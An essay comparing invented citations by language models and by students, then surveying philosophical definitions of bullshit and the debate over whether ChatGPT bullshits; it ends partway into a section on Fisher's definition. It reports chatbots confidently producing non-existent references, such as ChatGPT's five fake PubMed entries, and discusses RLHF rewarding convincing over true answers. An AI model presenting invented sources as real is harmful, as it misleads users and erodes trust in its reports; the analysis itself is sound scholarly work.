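# Made-up references by language models and by students: hallucination, confabulation and bullshit compared

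## Made-up references and the words used for them

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce such references when they write essays, literature reviews or legal briefs, and this fault is usually called hallucination. Students were also inventing sources years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Several writers have argued that "hallucination" is the wrong word for what the models do. The main alternatives are "bullshit" and "confabulation", which both come from the study of people.

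Two physicians described an early case in *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT* (Alkaissi and McFarlane, 2023), published in February 2023, when ChatGPT could not search the web. They asked it how an excess of the amino acid homocysteine weakens bone. It gave two correct mechanisms and an incorrect one involving vitamin K. When they asked for references to check the answer, ChatGPT gave five, all dated to the early 2000s. None of the titles existed, and the PubMed numbers, which identify articles in the main index of medical research, all belonged to unrelated papers.

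One of the five references was to "Homocysteine and bone metabolism" by "Kallajoki M, et al." in *Osteoporosis International* for October 2002, with volume, issue and page numbers. Its PubMed number belongs to a report on titanium staples in urological surgery, also published in October 2002. PubMed numbers run roughly in order of entry, so the number was wrong but from about the right time, though with one example this may be chance. When the physicians asked for more recent references, ChatGPT returned the same list with different years, again with PubMed numbers that belonged to other papers.

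In April 2015, an undergraduate at the University of Toronto handed in a report on young men's driving that quoted two professors directly. The bibliography gave their works as David Lake, "The Mindset of Media", University of Queens, 2008, and Jill Thompson, "Driving Habits of Young Males", Harvard University, 2011. The instructor could find no trace of either. In 2016, a university disciplinary panel pointed out that there is no "University of Queen's". At a second hearing, the student's father, who represented him, suggested without evidence that the sources were web pages that had since disappeared. In January 2018, the university's tribunal found it more likely than not that the student had knowingly submitted concocted references. The student appealed, and the university heard the appeal in February 2019.

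ChatGPT's entry has more bibliographic details than the student's, but otherwise they look much alike. Both give a surname, a title that suits the topic, a plausible publisher and a year.

### Five kinds of bad reference

Plenty of bad references point to works that do exist, so it helps to sort them.

Some entries are wholly invented. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 false citations that GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, had found in papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars in virtual environments, in a real engineering journal that never published it. Its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers attach to an article, was also false. As far as anyone could establish, the Toronto student's two professors were invented too.

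Other entries combine real authors, journals and topics into a work that nobody wrote. Ansari's sample includes a 2023 title on reverse-engineering part of the language model GPT-2, under the name "Nanda, N." A researcher named Neel Nanda published related work that year, but nothing with that title. The medical review *ChatGPT in medicine* reports something similar from its authors' own use of the chatbot. A search for the false titles found only real articles with similar titles.

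People also assemble references. Rogerson's *Detecting contract cheating in essay and report submissions* (2017) describes an entry for "Tribune, H." in a "Journal of Economy, Australia: Queensland Edition". No such journal exists, and the author was the *Herald Tribune*, a newspaper. The student had found the entry on a file-sharing site. According to Times Higher Education's *Tips for detecting and beating plagiarism*, she was adamant that H. Tribune was a real person, so she probably didn't make up the entry herself.

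Some references point to real works but get the details wrong. One NeurIPS citation names a real paper on how well language models reason, but omits two of its authors, adds someone who didn't write it, and gives the wrong conference and year. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify references, divides such errors into finer types, including swapped keywords, paraphrased titles, and misspelt or reordered names. Older software makes such errors too. The European Network for Academic Integrity warns that automatic synonym tools can turn *The International History Review* into *The Global History Review* and the author Charles Fisher into Charles Angler.

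Some references could count as either garbled or assembled. Another of Ansari's examples lists nine power-systems engineers who did publish together in 2020, but the title, volume and pages are all wrong. This could be a real paper described badly or an invented paper credited to real researchers. Ansari puts it in a category that covers both, and elsewhere describes it as a paper that its supposed authors never wrote. Ansari coded all 100 citations alone and concedes that the boundaries between categories can be ambiguous.

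A reference can also be accurate in every detail even if the person citing it has never read the work. Rogerson describes a student from South-East Asia whose essay listed four references in Polish. Two were standard papers that the class had discussed and that were easy to get in English. The student had bought the essay from a writer in Poland and had not checked it.

A work that does not exist can also gather citations when people cite it without reading it. Gizmodo's *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About* describes a non-existent paper by "Van der Geer" and others, which was in effect filler text. In 2017, a professor at Middlesex University found it in the bibliographies of at least 400 papers. Aaron Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, discusses another non-existent work with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Ansari found one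 of the false NeurIPS citations, word for word, in the first version of another group's preprint, and infers that a language model had learned it there. That may be so, but a person copying the citation from the preprint would have produced the same match.

Last, a cited work may be real but not support the claim. An essay from Rogerson's students on "power distance", a term for how people in different cultures regard inequality of power, cited a paper on electrical impedance. A less clear-cut case reached the University of Toronto tribunal over a political theory essay of December 2016. The professor objected to fifteen footnotes, mostly because the sources were irrelevant or did not support the argument. The panel accepted that a weak student might have misread some of the sources. But given all the footnotes together, and that the student was in fourth year, it concluded that they were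 there to provide a "patina of academic rigour".

The panel called these "concocted references" even though most of the works were real. Ansari counts real papers with wrong details as hallucinated citations. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026), a proposal for examiners of computing dissertations, uses the broadest definition, applying "fabrication" to non-existent works, corrupted details and real works that do not support the claim. In the strict sense, only wholly invented and assembled entries are fabricated references, and figures from studies that define the term differently do not measure the same thing. None of these schemes covers accurate references to works the writer has not read, because nobody can detect them from the page.

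### How a language model writes a reference

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of one) that might come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, though not always the likeliest, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Raising a setting called temperature makes the program pick less likely tokens more often, which gives more varied prose and more errors.

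The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in passages from a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. After each prediction, the training procedure compares the result with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. After pre-training, the model can continue text but is not yet very good at answering questions. In post-training, developers train it on examples of good replies and often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and the training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Post-training strongly affects how confident a model sounds and how often it abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know.

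The Kallajoki entry can be explained this way. The conversation so far is about homocysteine and osteoporosis, and someone has asked for references. A surname and an initial are a likely start. "Homocysteine", "bone" and "metabolism" are likely words for the title, and an osteoporosis journal is a likely place to publish it. Issue 10 fits October, and a number of the right length follows. Each piece fits the pieces before it, but the procedure never compares the finished reference with a catalogue.

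The model has no internal catalogue of papers. A famous paper appears so often in the training text, and in such similar words, that the most likely continuation may well be the correct reference. With an obscure paper, or a claim on which nobody has published, the model has still learned what references in that field look like, but it has had little or no chance to learn which one is right. The vitamin K mechanism was such a case, because the physicians asked for literature on a link that does not exist.

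To look a reference up, a program queries an index such as PubMed or Crossref and adds the matching records to the model's input, so the model only has to copy the reference. Tay notes that this works best for academic search tools, because they draw on a known, curated collection. General chatbots that search the open web cannot adopt the method as easily. Even in the better tools, a model can copy a reference correctly but misreport the work's findings, so the reference may still fail to support the claim it is cited for.

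The difference between remembering a reference and looking it up also explains why current chatbots can catch errors that chatbots make. Ali and Elawady took 100 citations from student dissertations, planted ten non-existent works and ten with corrupted details among them, and told two systems to check each entry against the indexes. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten non-existent works. Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine and missed one whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. The pilot was small, and Ali and Elawady do not report how many genuine references the systems wrongly flagged.

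### Hallucination, lying and honest error

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there. The physicians Alkaissi and McFarlane took the term "artificial hallucination" from Ji and colleagues' 2022 survey of research on programs that generate text. A common definition, which *The Readiness of ChatGPT to Write Scientific Case Reports Independently* repeats, is content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This suits a program that summarises a document, because the summary can be checked against the original. It fits a request for references less well, because the user has provided no source.

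The term was soon used more loosely. *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in a medical education journal, discussed another reference invented by ChatGPT and described a hallucination as a confident response that the training data do not seem to justify. The usual meaning is now even broader and covers any fluent, confident output that is false or unsupported. The clinical meaning still reappears, however. When Alkaissi and McFarlane asked ChatGPT to define the term, its answer referred to machines generating "seemingly realistic sensory experiences", which does not describe what had happened to their bibliography.

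One objection to the word "hallucination" is that it implies faulty perception, and a language model writing a bibliography is not misperceiving a journal article. In the paper *ChatGPT*, Emsley (2023), writing as editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, preferred "fabrications and falsifications". Those are standard terms for research misconduct, where they normally imply that somebody is to blame.

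On the traditional philosophical definition, a liar says something he or she believes to be false and intends the hearer to believe it. The Toronto student who quoted Professors Lake and Thompson was lying if he knew he had made them up, which is why the word "knowingly" mattered in the charge. The student who defended H. Tribune was apparently not lying on that point. To say that a model lied, one would first have to show that it has something like a belief about whether Kallajoki's article exists, and something like an intention to mislead.

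In an honest error, the writer believes the false statement and was trying to get it right. It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether an error was honest. In *AI and academic misconduct*, the OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, describes a postgraduate whose essay contained references that the university believed were hallucinated. The student denied using AI and said that the references were probably recorded wrongly because there were so many sources. The university upheld the allegation even though the student produced the correct sources and earlier drafts.

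Confabulation is a false account of one's own past or reasons, which the speaker gives without meaning to deceive and usually believes. Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is speech or writing by someone indifferent to whether it is true. Jamaluddin, Gaffar and Din (2023), however, give "confabulation" as another name for machine hallucination in *Hallucination*.

Which of these words fits depends on what happens in the model when it produces a reference like the Kallajoki entry, and that is partly an empirical question. Whether students and models make up references for the same reason is also partly empirical. A student short of sources and a model short of training data may both fill the gap because an answer is rewarded more than a blank, or their made-up references may only look alike. Even if the cause is the same, we would still need to ask where the comparison with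 people fails. A student who makes up a book usually knows that he never held it. It is much less clear whether a model has anything like that knowledge, and whether it affects what the model writes.

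## What bullshit means as a technical term

In ordinary English, "bullshit" is mostly a term of abuse. Its narrower sense in philosophy comes from Harry Frankfurt, who published an essay on it in 1986 and later turned the essay into a small book, *On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 2005). Most later definitions are revisions of his or responses to it.

### Frankfurt's account

One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July speaker who talks about "our great and blessed country" and the divine guidance of its founders. The speaker wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, and he doesn't much care what they believe about the founders. He isn't lying, because he isn't trying to make them believe something he thinks is false.

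A stranger example comes from Fania Pascal, who knew the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. After she had her tonsils out, she told him that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein was disgusted and replied that she did not know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt admits that the reaction sounds absurd and that Wittgenstein may have been joking, but he takes the story at face value. On his reading, Wittgenstein objected that Pascal had described her feeling in a very specific way without trying to get it right. This differs from lying, because she really did feel bad, and from making a careless mistake about dogs. For Frankfurt, "indifference to how things really are" is the essence of bullshit.

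A liar must think he knows what is true, and if he wants people to believe him, he has to fit his falsehood to the facts around it. A bullshitter has more freedom because he is willing to make up those facts too. Most people treat the falsity of a statement as a reason not to make it, even if they often override that reason. A bullshitter doesn't treat it as a reason for or against, so what he says can be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still fake because of how it was made.

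Frankfurt also thinks that every bullshitter "misrepresents what he is up to" by posing as someone who is trying to tell the truth, even if he doesn't mislead his audience about the facts or his own beliefs. This separates bullshit from a "bull session", in which friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex. The friends may not believe what they say, but they all know this and nobody pretends otherwise.

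Frankfurt says there is so much bullshit because it is unavoidable when people have to talk about things they know too little about. This seems too strong, since they could usually say that they don't know. It is more plausible when they would lose something by saying so, as in an exam.

### One false reference, three students

The Toronto student's bibliography included Jill Thompson, "Driving Habits of Young Males", Harvard University, 2011. Suppose that no such work exists and that three students each put this entry at the end of an essay.

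Maya read two reports on young drivers last term and is writing from memory. She has mixed up their details so badly that the entry fits neither, but she believes it is correct. Leo has read nothing on the subject. He makes up Jill Thompson and her report, and he knows that the report doesn't exist. Ivy has a vague idea that somebody called Thompson works on driving and that American universities publish reports of this sort, so she writes down something plausible. For all she knows, the report exists, but she doesn't care whether it does as long as she gets the marks.

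On Frankfurt's account, Maya has made an honest error, Leo has lied, and only Ivy has bullshitted about the reference. Maya may have been careless, but she was trying to give a real source. Leo wants the marker to believe in a report he knows is fictitious, so he has to take account of the facts, for instance by not crediting the report to someone whose work the marker knows well. Ivy would still have been bullshitting even if Harvard turned out to have published exactly the report she cited, making her entry true.

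Ivy's state of mind is probably rarer than Leo's. Someone who invents an author, a title and a year has good reason to think no matching work exists, because a match would be a remarkable coincidence. Ivy can be unsure only because she is drawing on a half-memory. A student who copied an entry from a stranger's bibliography would be unsure too. So many references invented by students may be lies in Frankfurt's sense, even though a bluffing student seems like a typical bullshitter.

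The answer also depends on how one defines lying. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, follow Frankfurt in holding that a liar must believe that what he says is false. They note that a few philosophers, including Thomas Carson, require only that he not believe it to be true. By that looser definition, Ivy has also lied.

An entry in a bibliography isn't a sentence, so it is not obvious what a student claims by writing one. At a minimum, she conveys that the work exists, and usually also that she has read it and that it supports her argument. Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, argues that people can bullshit through what they imply as well as through what they state. In his example, Ann asks whether Smith has a girlfriend. Bea has no idea but wants to seem well informed, so she answers truthfully that Smith has been visiting New York a lot. A student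 can do much the same by accurately citing a real book without caring whether it supports her claim.

### Four conditions and their counterexamples

The philosopher Andreas Stokke has summarised Frankfurt's view in four conditions, which Fisher (2024) reports:

1. The bullshitter is indifferent to whether what she says is true or false.
2. She is indifferent to what her audience believes.
3. She intends to deceive her audience into thinking that she isn't bullshitting.
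4. Bullshitting and lying are incompatible.

Fisher's example is a politician who tells the residents of a town that its people make it wonderful. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and he doesn't mind whether they agree as long as they think he is sincere. He meets the conditions easily, but philosophers have found counterexamples to each one.

Carson's *Lying and Deception* (2010) contains an apparent counterexample to the claim that bullshit requires indifference to truth. A student cannot answer an exam question but hopes for some credit if the teacher thinks she misunderstood it. She knows that she will lose marks for anything false, so she takes great care to write only true things, although she knows they don't answer the question. This looks like bullshit, yet she cares very much whether her sentences are true. Cova, in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, uses the term "truth-tracking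 bullshit" and argues that earlier accounts based on how people produce bullshit cannot accommodate it.

A student can bluff about her reading without fabricating any references. She could list ten real works, check every detail against a library catalogue and open none of them.

Stokke's own counterexample is Lisa, who is planning a fishing trip with friends. She has no idea what the fishing is like at the lake, but she is excited and tells them it is outstanding, which she very much wants to be true. Briciu agrees with Stokke that many people would call her claim bullshit. A defender of Frankfurt could answer that Lisa is only a wishful thinker, and it is hard to see what would settle the matter. Briciu concedes that philosophers test these definitions against people's intuitions about particular cases, and that those intuitions differ.

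Ivy doesn't meet the condition about the audience's beliefs, because she wants the marker to believe that Thompson's report exists. Otherwise she may lose marks or face a misconduct charge. If we apply the condition strictly, she isn't bullshitting, and neither is almost anyone else who fakes a source. Stokke and Fallis discuss a similar case, in which Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella before he travels to Chicago. She tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, though she believes the opposite. Her plan works only if Tom believes her, yet some people feel that she is bullshitting as well as lying. The Fourth of July speaker doesn't need to be believed, because his listeners can reject everything he says about the founders and still think him a patriot. Frankfurt allows that a bullshitter attends to the facts when they affect his chances of getting away with it, and he could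 allow an interest in the marker's beliefs for the same reason.

Frankfurt's own book contains a counterexample to the condition about deceiving the audience, since it is hard to believe that Pascal wanted Wittgenstein to think she was trying to be accurate about injured dogs. Critical Muslim's *Enemies of Truth* reports that Kenyon, a philosopher who has written about Donald Trump's speech, counts as bullshit some falsehoods too incredible for Trump to have meant them to convince anyone. A speaker who doesn't expect anyone to believe him has little reason to conceal his indifference to the truth. If these cases count as bullshit, then bullshit doesn't require an intention to deceive. Writers on language models have called bullshit without that intention "soft".

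Frankfurt gave up the claim that nobody can lie and bullshit at once. Stokke and Fallis quote his 2002 reply to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, where he presumes that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is, so their advertisements are bullshit. But advertisers may also know that a claim about their product is false, and then they are lying as well. Stokke and Fallis construct a similar case from the Fourth of July speech. The speaker tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree after doing enough research to conclude that it never happened. She is lying, but she would have told the story whether or not it was true, because she only wants to look patriotic.

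### Evidence, inquiry and the audience

In earlier work, Stokke and Fallis proposed that what makes someone a bullshitter is indifference to inquiry, not indifference to the truth of their own statements. They use "inquiry" to mean cooperating to share true information through conversation. They think people in a conversation are usually trying to answer particular questions. Carson's exam student says only true things, but she has no interest in helping to answer the question she was asked, so on their view she is bullshitting.

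Louise is only a liar on this definition. She raises the question of Chicago's weather and tries to get Tom to settle on a particular answer that she believes is false. Leo similarly tries to get the marker to accept that Thompson wrote a report. Ivy also offers an answer, but she doesn't care whether it is right. The verdicts on the three references are therefore much the same on the inquiry view as on Frankfurt's account, but the two views differ over the student whose statements are all true.

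Other philosophers define bullshit as speaking without adequate evidence. Briciu defends a version of this definition. He starts from people like Lisa, who care about the truth but not about whether they have any grounds for what they say, and then drops the requirement of indifference altogether. One of his examples is a parent who researches vaccines on the internet, becomes convinced that they cause autism and tells everyone who asks. She may care a good deal about evidence, but she has handled it badly. Briciu calls this carelessness and connects it with the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers in a conversation must have adequate evidence for what they say. How much evidence is adequate depends on the subject and the standards that apply.

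This could make Maya a bullshitter. If she mentioned the report to a friend, her memory would probably be good enough, but readers of a bibliography expect the writer to have checked the details against the work itself, and she hasn't. Briciu's definition lets a marker ask what evidence a student had without guessing at her attitude to truth. But it puts Maya in the same category as Ivy, although Maya was trying to name a real report and Ivy wasn't. That difference is important to anyone who wants to know why people make up references.

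Kenyon and Jennifer Saul (2022), as Fisher reports their view, define bullshitting as speaking with insufficient concern for the audience. The philosopher Kotzee points out that telling people a truth usually does them a favour, and telling them a falsehood a disservice. Anyone who looks for Thompson's report will waste the same amount of time whoever wrote the entry. Neither Ivy nor Leo shows concern for that reader, so lack of concern alone doesn't distinguish bullshit from an ordinary selfish lie. It is also less clear what a student owes a single marker, who probably knows the subject already and isn't relying on the essay for information.

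### Cohen's bullshit

All these definitions concern what the speaker does or thinks. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, was more interested in the text. He noticed that the Oxford English Dictionary gives the noun two senses, nonsense or rubbish and trivial or insincere talk. Frankfurt's account is close to insincere talk, which depends on the speaker's state of mind, but a text can be nonsense whatever its author was thinking.

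Cohen focuses on a kind of nonsense in academic writing that he calls "unclarifiable unclarity". A passage has this fault if it is obscure and nobody can make it clear without turning it into a recognisably different claim. He offers a partial test, which is that a passage is unclear if adding or removing a "not" makes it no more or less plausible. Honest people can write or repeat such passages. Cohen quotes a sentence about dialectic by the philosopher Étienne Balibar as a paradigm of bullshit, and adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker.

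Frankfurt's reply to Cohen is now a postscript to the anniversary edition of his book. According to Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), a review of that edition, Frankfurt complained that Cohen had declined to define "clear". He also asked how unclear a text has to be to count as bullshit, and how anyone could know that it was unclear by nature. A work that seems absurd at first may be original and difficult, and scholars may later make sense of it. According to Briciu, Frankfurt also objected that many of Cohen's examples can be restated clearly, and that they then often turn out to be trite. Briciu himself argues that only meaningless sentences would pass the negation test, which would mean that Cohen has given ordinary nonsense a new name.

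These are serious problems for Cohen's definition, but they don't show that Frankfurt's covers all bullshit. Cohen came to think that he and Frankfurt had described different things. Practical Ethics' *The weaponization of bullshit* (2022) takes the same view and suggests there may be other kinds that fit neither account.

The Thompson entry is clear, whoever wrote it, so it isn't the kind of bullshit that mainly interested Cohen. He also counted texts with other faults as bullshit, including arguments that are grossly insensitive to the evidence. An essay that relied heavily on non-existent reports might be bullshit in that sense. But Cohen judges only the text, so if Maya, Leo and Ivy had all written the same essay, it would be equally bullshit in all three cases.

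For some purposes this is an advantage. Cohen recommends criticising the product, which we can see, rather than the hidden process that led to it, partly because we might otherwise accuse innocent people of not caring about truth. A marker can follow this advice by striking out the reference and the claim that depends on it. The advice is less useful to a misconduct panel that has to decide whether the student acted knowingly.

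### Lying about a source without caring about the essay

Leo lied about Thompson's report, but that tells us little about his attitude to the rest of his essay. Frankfurt discusses a line from Eric Ambler's novel *Dirty Story*, in which a father advises his son never to tell a lie when he can bullshit his way through. The words "way through" matter to Frankfurt because a lie puts one falsehood in one place, whereas someone who bullshits his way through is prepared to keep saying whatever the situation requires. Leo may tell a specific lie on the last page of an essay that he has otherwise filled with whatever sounded suitable.

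Suppose a student, Leo, writes that young men drive more dangerously than other people and cites Thompson, a source he invented. He may be convinced of the claim because he read it somewhere, and have invented Thompson because he can't find the original source and wants the marker to accept the claim. He is then lying about the reference to support a conclusion that he believes and cares about. Alternatively, he may have invented Thompson because the assignment requires five sources and he has four, and he would happily have argued that young men are excellent drivers if that had been easier to write. In that case he is indifferent to the truth of the whole essay, even though he knows that the reference is false.

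Stokke and Fallis tentatively propose a test that helps to separate the two versions. A speaker is not guided by the truth in making a statement if both of these are so:

- If she believed the statement to be true, she would make it for certain reasons.
- If she believed it to be false, she would make it for the same reasons.

They apply it to Jerry, who gets out of a dinner invitation by falsely claiming that he is eating with his mother that night. He says this to avoid hurting his host's feelings. If he had been seeing his mother, he would have said so because it was true. His reason would have been different, so he is lying but not bullshitting. The speaker with the cherry tree story would have the same reason whether or not her story was true, so she is doing both.

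The Leo who has lost his source resembles Jerry. If he had known of a real report by Thompson, he would have cited it because it supported his claim. The Leo who needs a fifth source would have cited a real report simply to reach five. By this test he is bullshitting about the reference as well as lying about it. That goes beyond Frankfurt's original account, which treated lying and bullshitting as incompatible, though it fits what Frankfurt conceded about advertisers. Indifference about a reference doesn't prove indifference about the essay, since a student could add a fifth source in this spirit and still take the essay's argument seriously.

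The test works less well when people have several reasons for saying something, and Stokke and Fallis acknowledge that we rarely say something only because it is true. A student with five genuine sources cites them partly because her marks depend on it, and nobody would call that bullshit. To apply the test to a real student, one would need to know which reason mattered most and what she would have done if circumstances had been different.

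Sometimes the essay itself suggests that the student was bullshitting. The Toronto panel decided that the footnotes in the political theory essay were there for show. That came close to accusing the student of bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, even though most of the sources existed.

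## The view that language models bullshit, and its critics

In June 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, of the University of Glasgow, published *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a paper that uses the word in Frankfurt's sense. Times Higher Education reported that year that the paper had been read more than 400,000 times.

One of the Glasgow philosophers' examples is the list of five non-existent references that ChatGPT gave to Alkaissi and McFarlane. The philosophers call the list bullshit, though most people would call it a hallucination. On their view, the two correct mechanisms that ChatGPT gave in the same conversation were bullshit too.

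### The argument for soft bullshit

Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers build a language model to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. They do not build it to represent how things are.
2. If the model has no intentions, it does not intend to say anything true.
3. If it has intentions, they follow its design, so it intends to be convincing and not to be accurate.
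4. Either way, the model is indifferent to whether its output is true.
5. Text produced with indifference to its truth is bullshit.
6. So everything the model writes is bullshit, including the parts that are true.

The first premise rests on how models choose the next token. Hicks and his colleagues accept that this often produces true sentences. People write truths more often than chance would predict, so a likely continuation is often true. But human bullshitters also say many true things, partly because it makes them more convincing. For example, a student bluffing about the French Revolution will probably get the date of the fall of the Bastille right.

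The second and third premises cover both possibilities, so the argument doesn't depend on whether models have intentions. But it does depend on a broader definition of bullshit than Frankfurt's, since he thought a bullshitter always disguises what he is up to. Hicks and his colleagues call bullshit with that disguise "hard" and bullshit without it "soft". They argue that we need the soft kind to make sense of some of Frankfurt's examples, such as Pascal's remark about the run-over dog. Advertisers who suggest that smokers are as brave as cowboys don't seem to be pretending to believe it.

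They also think that soft bullshit does the same harm. Frankfurt worried that people would stop respecting the difference between true and false, and this could happen even if no one was disguising anything.

One objection is that a rock doesn't care about the truth either, and nobody thinks that rocks bullshit. Hicks and his colleagues reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like assertions, and that its design makes them convincing.

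### Lies, hallucinations and hard bullshit

The Glasgow philosophers reject "lie" because they doubt that models have beliefs to contradict. They share the objection that "hallucination" implies faulty perception, and add that it wrongly suggests something unusual happens when the output is false, since the model produces true and false sentences by the same process. They reject "confabulation" for similar reasons.

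They also make a practical objection: if the problem were faulty perception, connecting the model to real sources should fix it. They report that connecting ChatGPT to databases and mathematical software had helped only a little, because it sent badly worded queries or misread the replies. That evidence is from 2023 and is now dated. In Ali and Elawady's pilot, two current systems caught nearly all the non-existent works by searching the indexes. Checking a list is easier than writing one, but connecting a model to real sources now looks much more promising.

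Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. Hicks and his colleagues suggest two ways in which a model might have something like this. First, training resembles selective breeding, and some philosophers think that selection can give a thing aims or something close to them. Second, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires when this helps us to predict it. Hicks and his colleagues think we would predict ChatGPT better by supposing that it wants to pass for a normal person in conversation than by supposing that it wants to tell the truth. Either way, its aim would be to seem like a speaker with thoughts of its own.

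They concede that this step relies on controversial views about the mind. It is also hard to reconcile with their view that advertising is soft bullshit because people expect it to mislead. ChatGPT's users generally know that they are using a program, so by the same reasoning its output should be soft bullshit too. A student who hands in that output as his own essay is different, because he is hiding that he used the program.

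### Who does the bullshitting?

Hicks and his colleagues consider whether that student is the bullshitter and ChatGPT, which they call a "bullshit machine", is only his tool. They argue that a student who cared about accuracy wouldn't use a program notorious for inventing sources. He does care about some things, since he would notice if he asked for an essay on the philosophy of science and got a recipe for Bakewell tarts. But they aren't satisfied with treating the program as a mere tool. A student who bullshits with a thesaurus chooses the impressive words himself, whereas the person who asked ChatGPT about homocysteine didn't choose the Kallajoki reference.

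Calling the user the bullshitter also works only for some users. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* describes a lawyer who used ChatGPT to research a legal brief in 2023 and ended up with citations to nonexistent cases. If he trusted the program, he was careless but not bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. The charge fits Alkaissi and McFarlane even less well, because they asked for references in order to check what ChatGPT had told them.

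The developers might also be the source of the bullshit. Hicks and his colleagues think that someone involved is trying to deceive the reader about what the program is, and that this is enough to call the output hard bullshit. But a company can care about accuracy and still release an unreliable product. Wyatt, in *Output first*, a set of lecture slides on the debate, quotes OpenAI as saying that it is working hard to make its systems more reliable. Neither a company's description of its own efforts nor its systems' errors prove much about whether it cares about accuracy.

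An assertion may be bullshit even if nobody involved has a bad attitude to the truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) defines an assertion as bullshit when the rewards for impressing an audience, rather than the evidence, govern it. The paper claims that the qualities people reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), such as fluency, helpfulness and tone, do not encode truth. It calls the result "structural indifference".

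An exam can also reward answers regardless of whether they are true. Suppose the marker gives credit for a long bibliography and never checks it. Maya misremembers a real report, while Ivy writes down something plausible without caring whether it exists. They face the same rewards, but only Ivy is bullshitting. To judge whether a person is bullshitting, we therefore also need to know how they respond to the rewards. The gap between rewards and response may be smaller for a model, because training adjusts its parameters directly. Even so, truth can still influence RLHF. If a rater looks up a reference, finds nothing and marks the answer down, the training will make such answers less likely.

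### Whether something without a mind can be indifferent

The argument for soft bullshit moves from "the model does not intend to say anything true" to "the model is indifferent to truth". The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* notes that many philosophers have accepted something like this step. Fisher points out that one could resist it by insisting that indifference is itself an attitude and that a mindless program has no attitudes. Hicks and his colleagues can reply that Frankfurt describes a bullshitter as paying no attention to the truth, which sounds like merely the absence of an attitude.

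But everyone Frankfurt describes could have paid attention to whether what they said was true. In a 2025 reply that Wyatt summarises, Gunkel and Coghlan argue that a human soft bullshitter can care whether he is right, while it is highly contentious whether a model can. They conclude that comparing a model to a human bullshitter anthropomorphises the model. That conclusion is awkward for Hicks and his colleagues, who make the same complaint about "hallucination".

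Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, also thinks that people have been too quick to conclude that models bullshit. According to one blogger's summary of the paper, he holds that the output may resemble bullshit, but the models lack the intentions and aims of Frankfurt's bullshitters. The obvious reply is that soft bullshit, by definition, doesn't require those aims. But the examples that motivated this definition all involve people with aims. Pascal and the advertisers may not have been disguising what they were doing, but Pascal wanted to say how ill she felt and the advertisers wanted to sell cigarettes. These cases suggest that someone can bullshit without intending to disguise what they are doing, but not that they can bullshit without any intention at all.

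Routledge (2025) argues in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* that bullshit is objectionable because of the bullshitter's aim, which ChatGPT lacks. Frankfurt thought that our institutions depend on respect for truth, and that a bullshitter threatens this respect by pursuing some other motive regardless of the truth. Routledge argues that indifference to truth without such a motive isn't enough for bullshit. An actor rehearsing a script and a singer singing lyrics are indifferent to whether their words are true, but they aren't bullshitting.

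The actor and the singer do show that indifference to the truth of one's words isn't enough to make them bullshit. Wyatt notices a similar problem with questions. People who ask questions aren't concerned with whether they're true, because questions aren't true or false, so he presumes that Hicks and his colleagues mean only assertions. That restriction also excludes the actor and the singer, since neither is asserting anything. But a chatbot that lists five references in reply to a request at least appears to be asserting that they exist.

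Fisher also doubts that a language model is asserting anything. On the usual view in the philosophy of language, someone says something only if they have the right intentions. The wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to spell "hi", but neither has said anything. If a model has no intentions, it doesn't say anything either, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

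Hicks and his colleagues anticipate a version of this worry. They say it is widely agreed that a model's sentences are meaningful, and that even if the model isn't strictly expressing claims, we can still usefully talk as if it were. ChatGPT also differs from the stones in an important way, as Fisher accepts. Stones would spell out a greeting only by accident, but ChatGPT answers questions because its developers designed it to.

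A speaking clock is a bigger problem for the argument. It has no intentions, so it doesn't intend to give the right time, yet callers treat its announcements as statements of fact. By the reasoning about models without intentions, everything it announces is soft bullshit, even if it is never wrong. Hicks and his colleagues could reply that engineers designed the clock to be accurate, whereas developers designed ChatGPT to be convincing. That reply is sensible, but it makes the absence of a mind irrelevant. Whether a model bullshits would then depend on what its developers designed and trained it to do, so some models might bullshit and others might not.

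### Fisher's definition and John Major's pond

Fisher keeps the comparison with bullshit, but her definition doesn't require mental states. She says a system engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it responds to a request for facts with a claim without first assessing whether the claim is true. The definition doesn't apply when someone asks for a short story.

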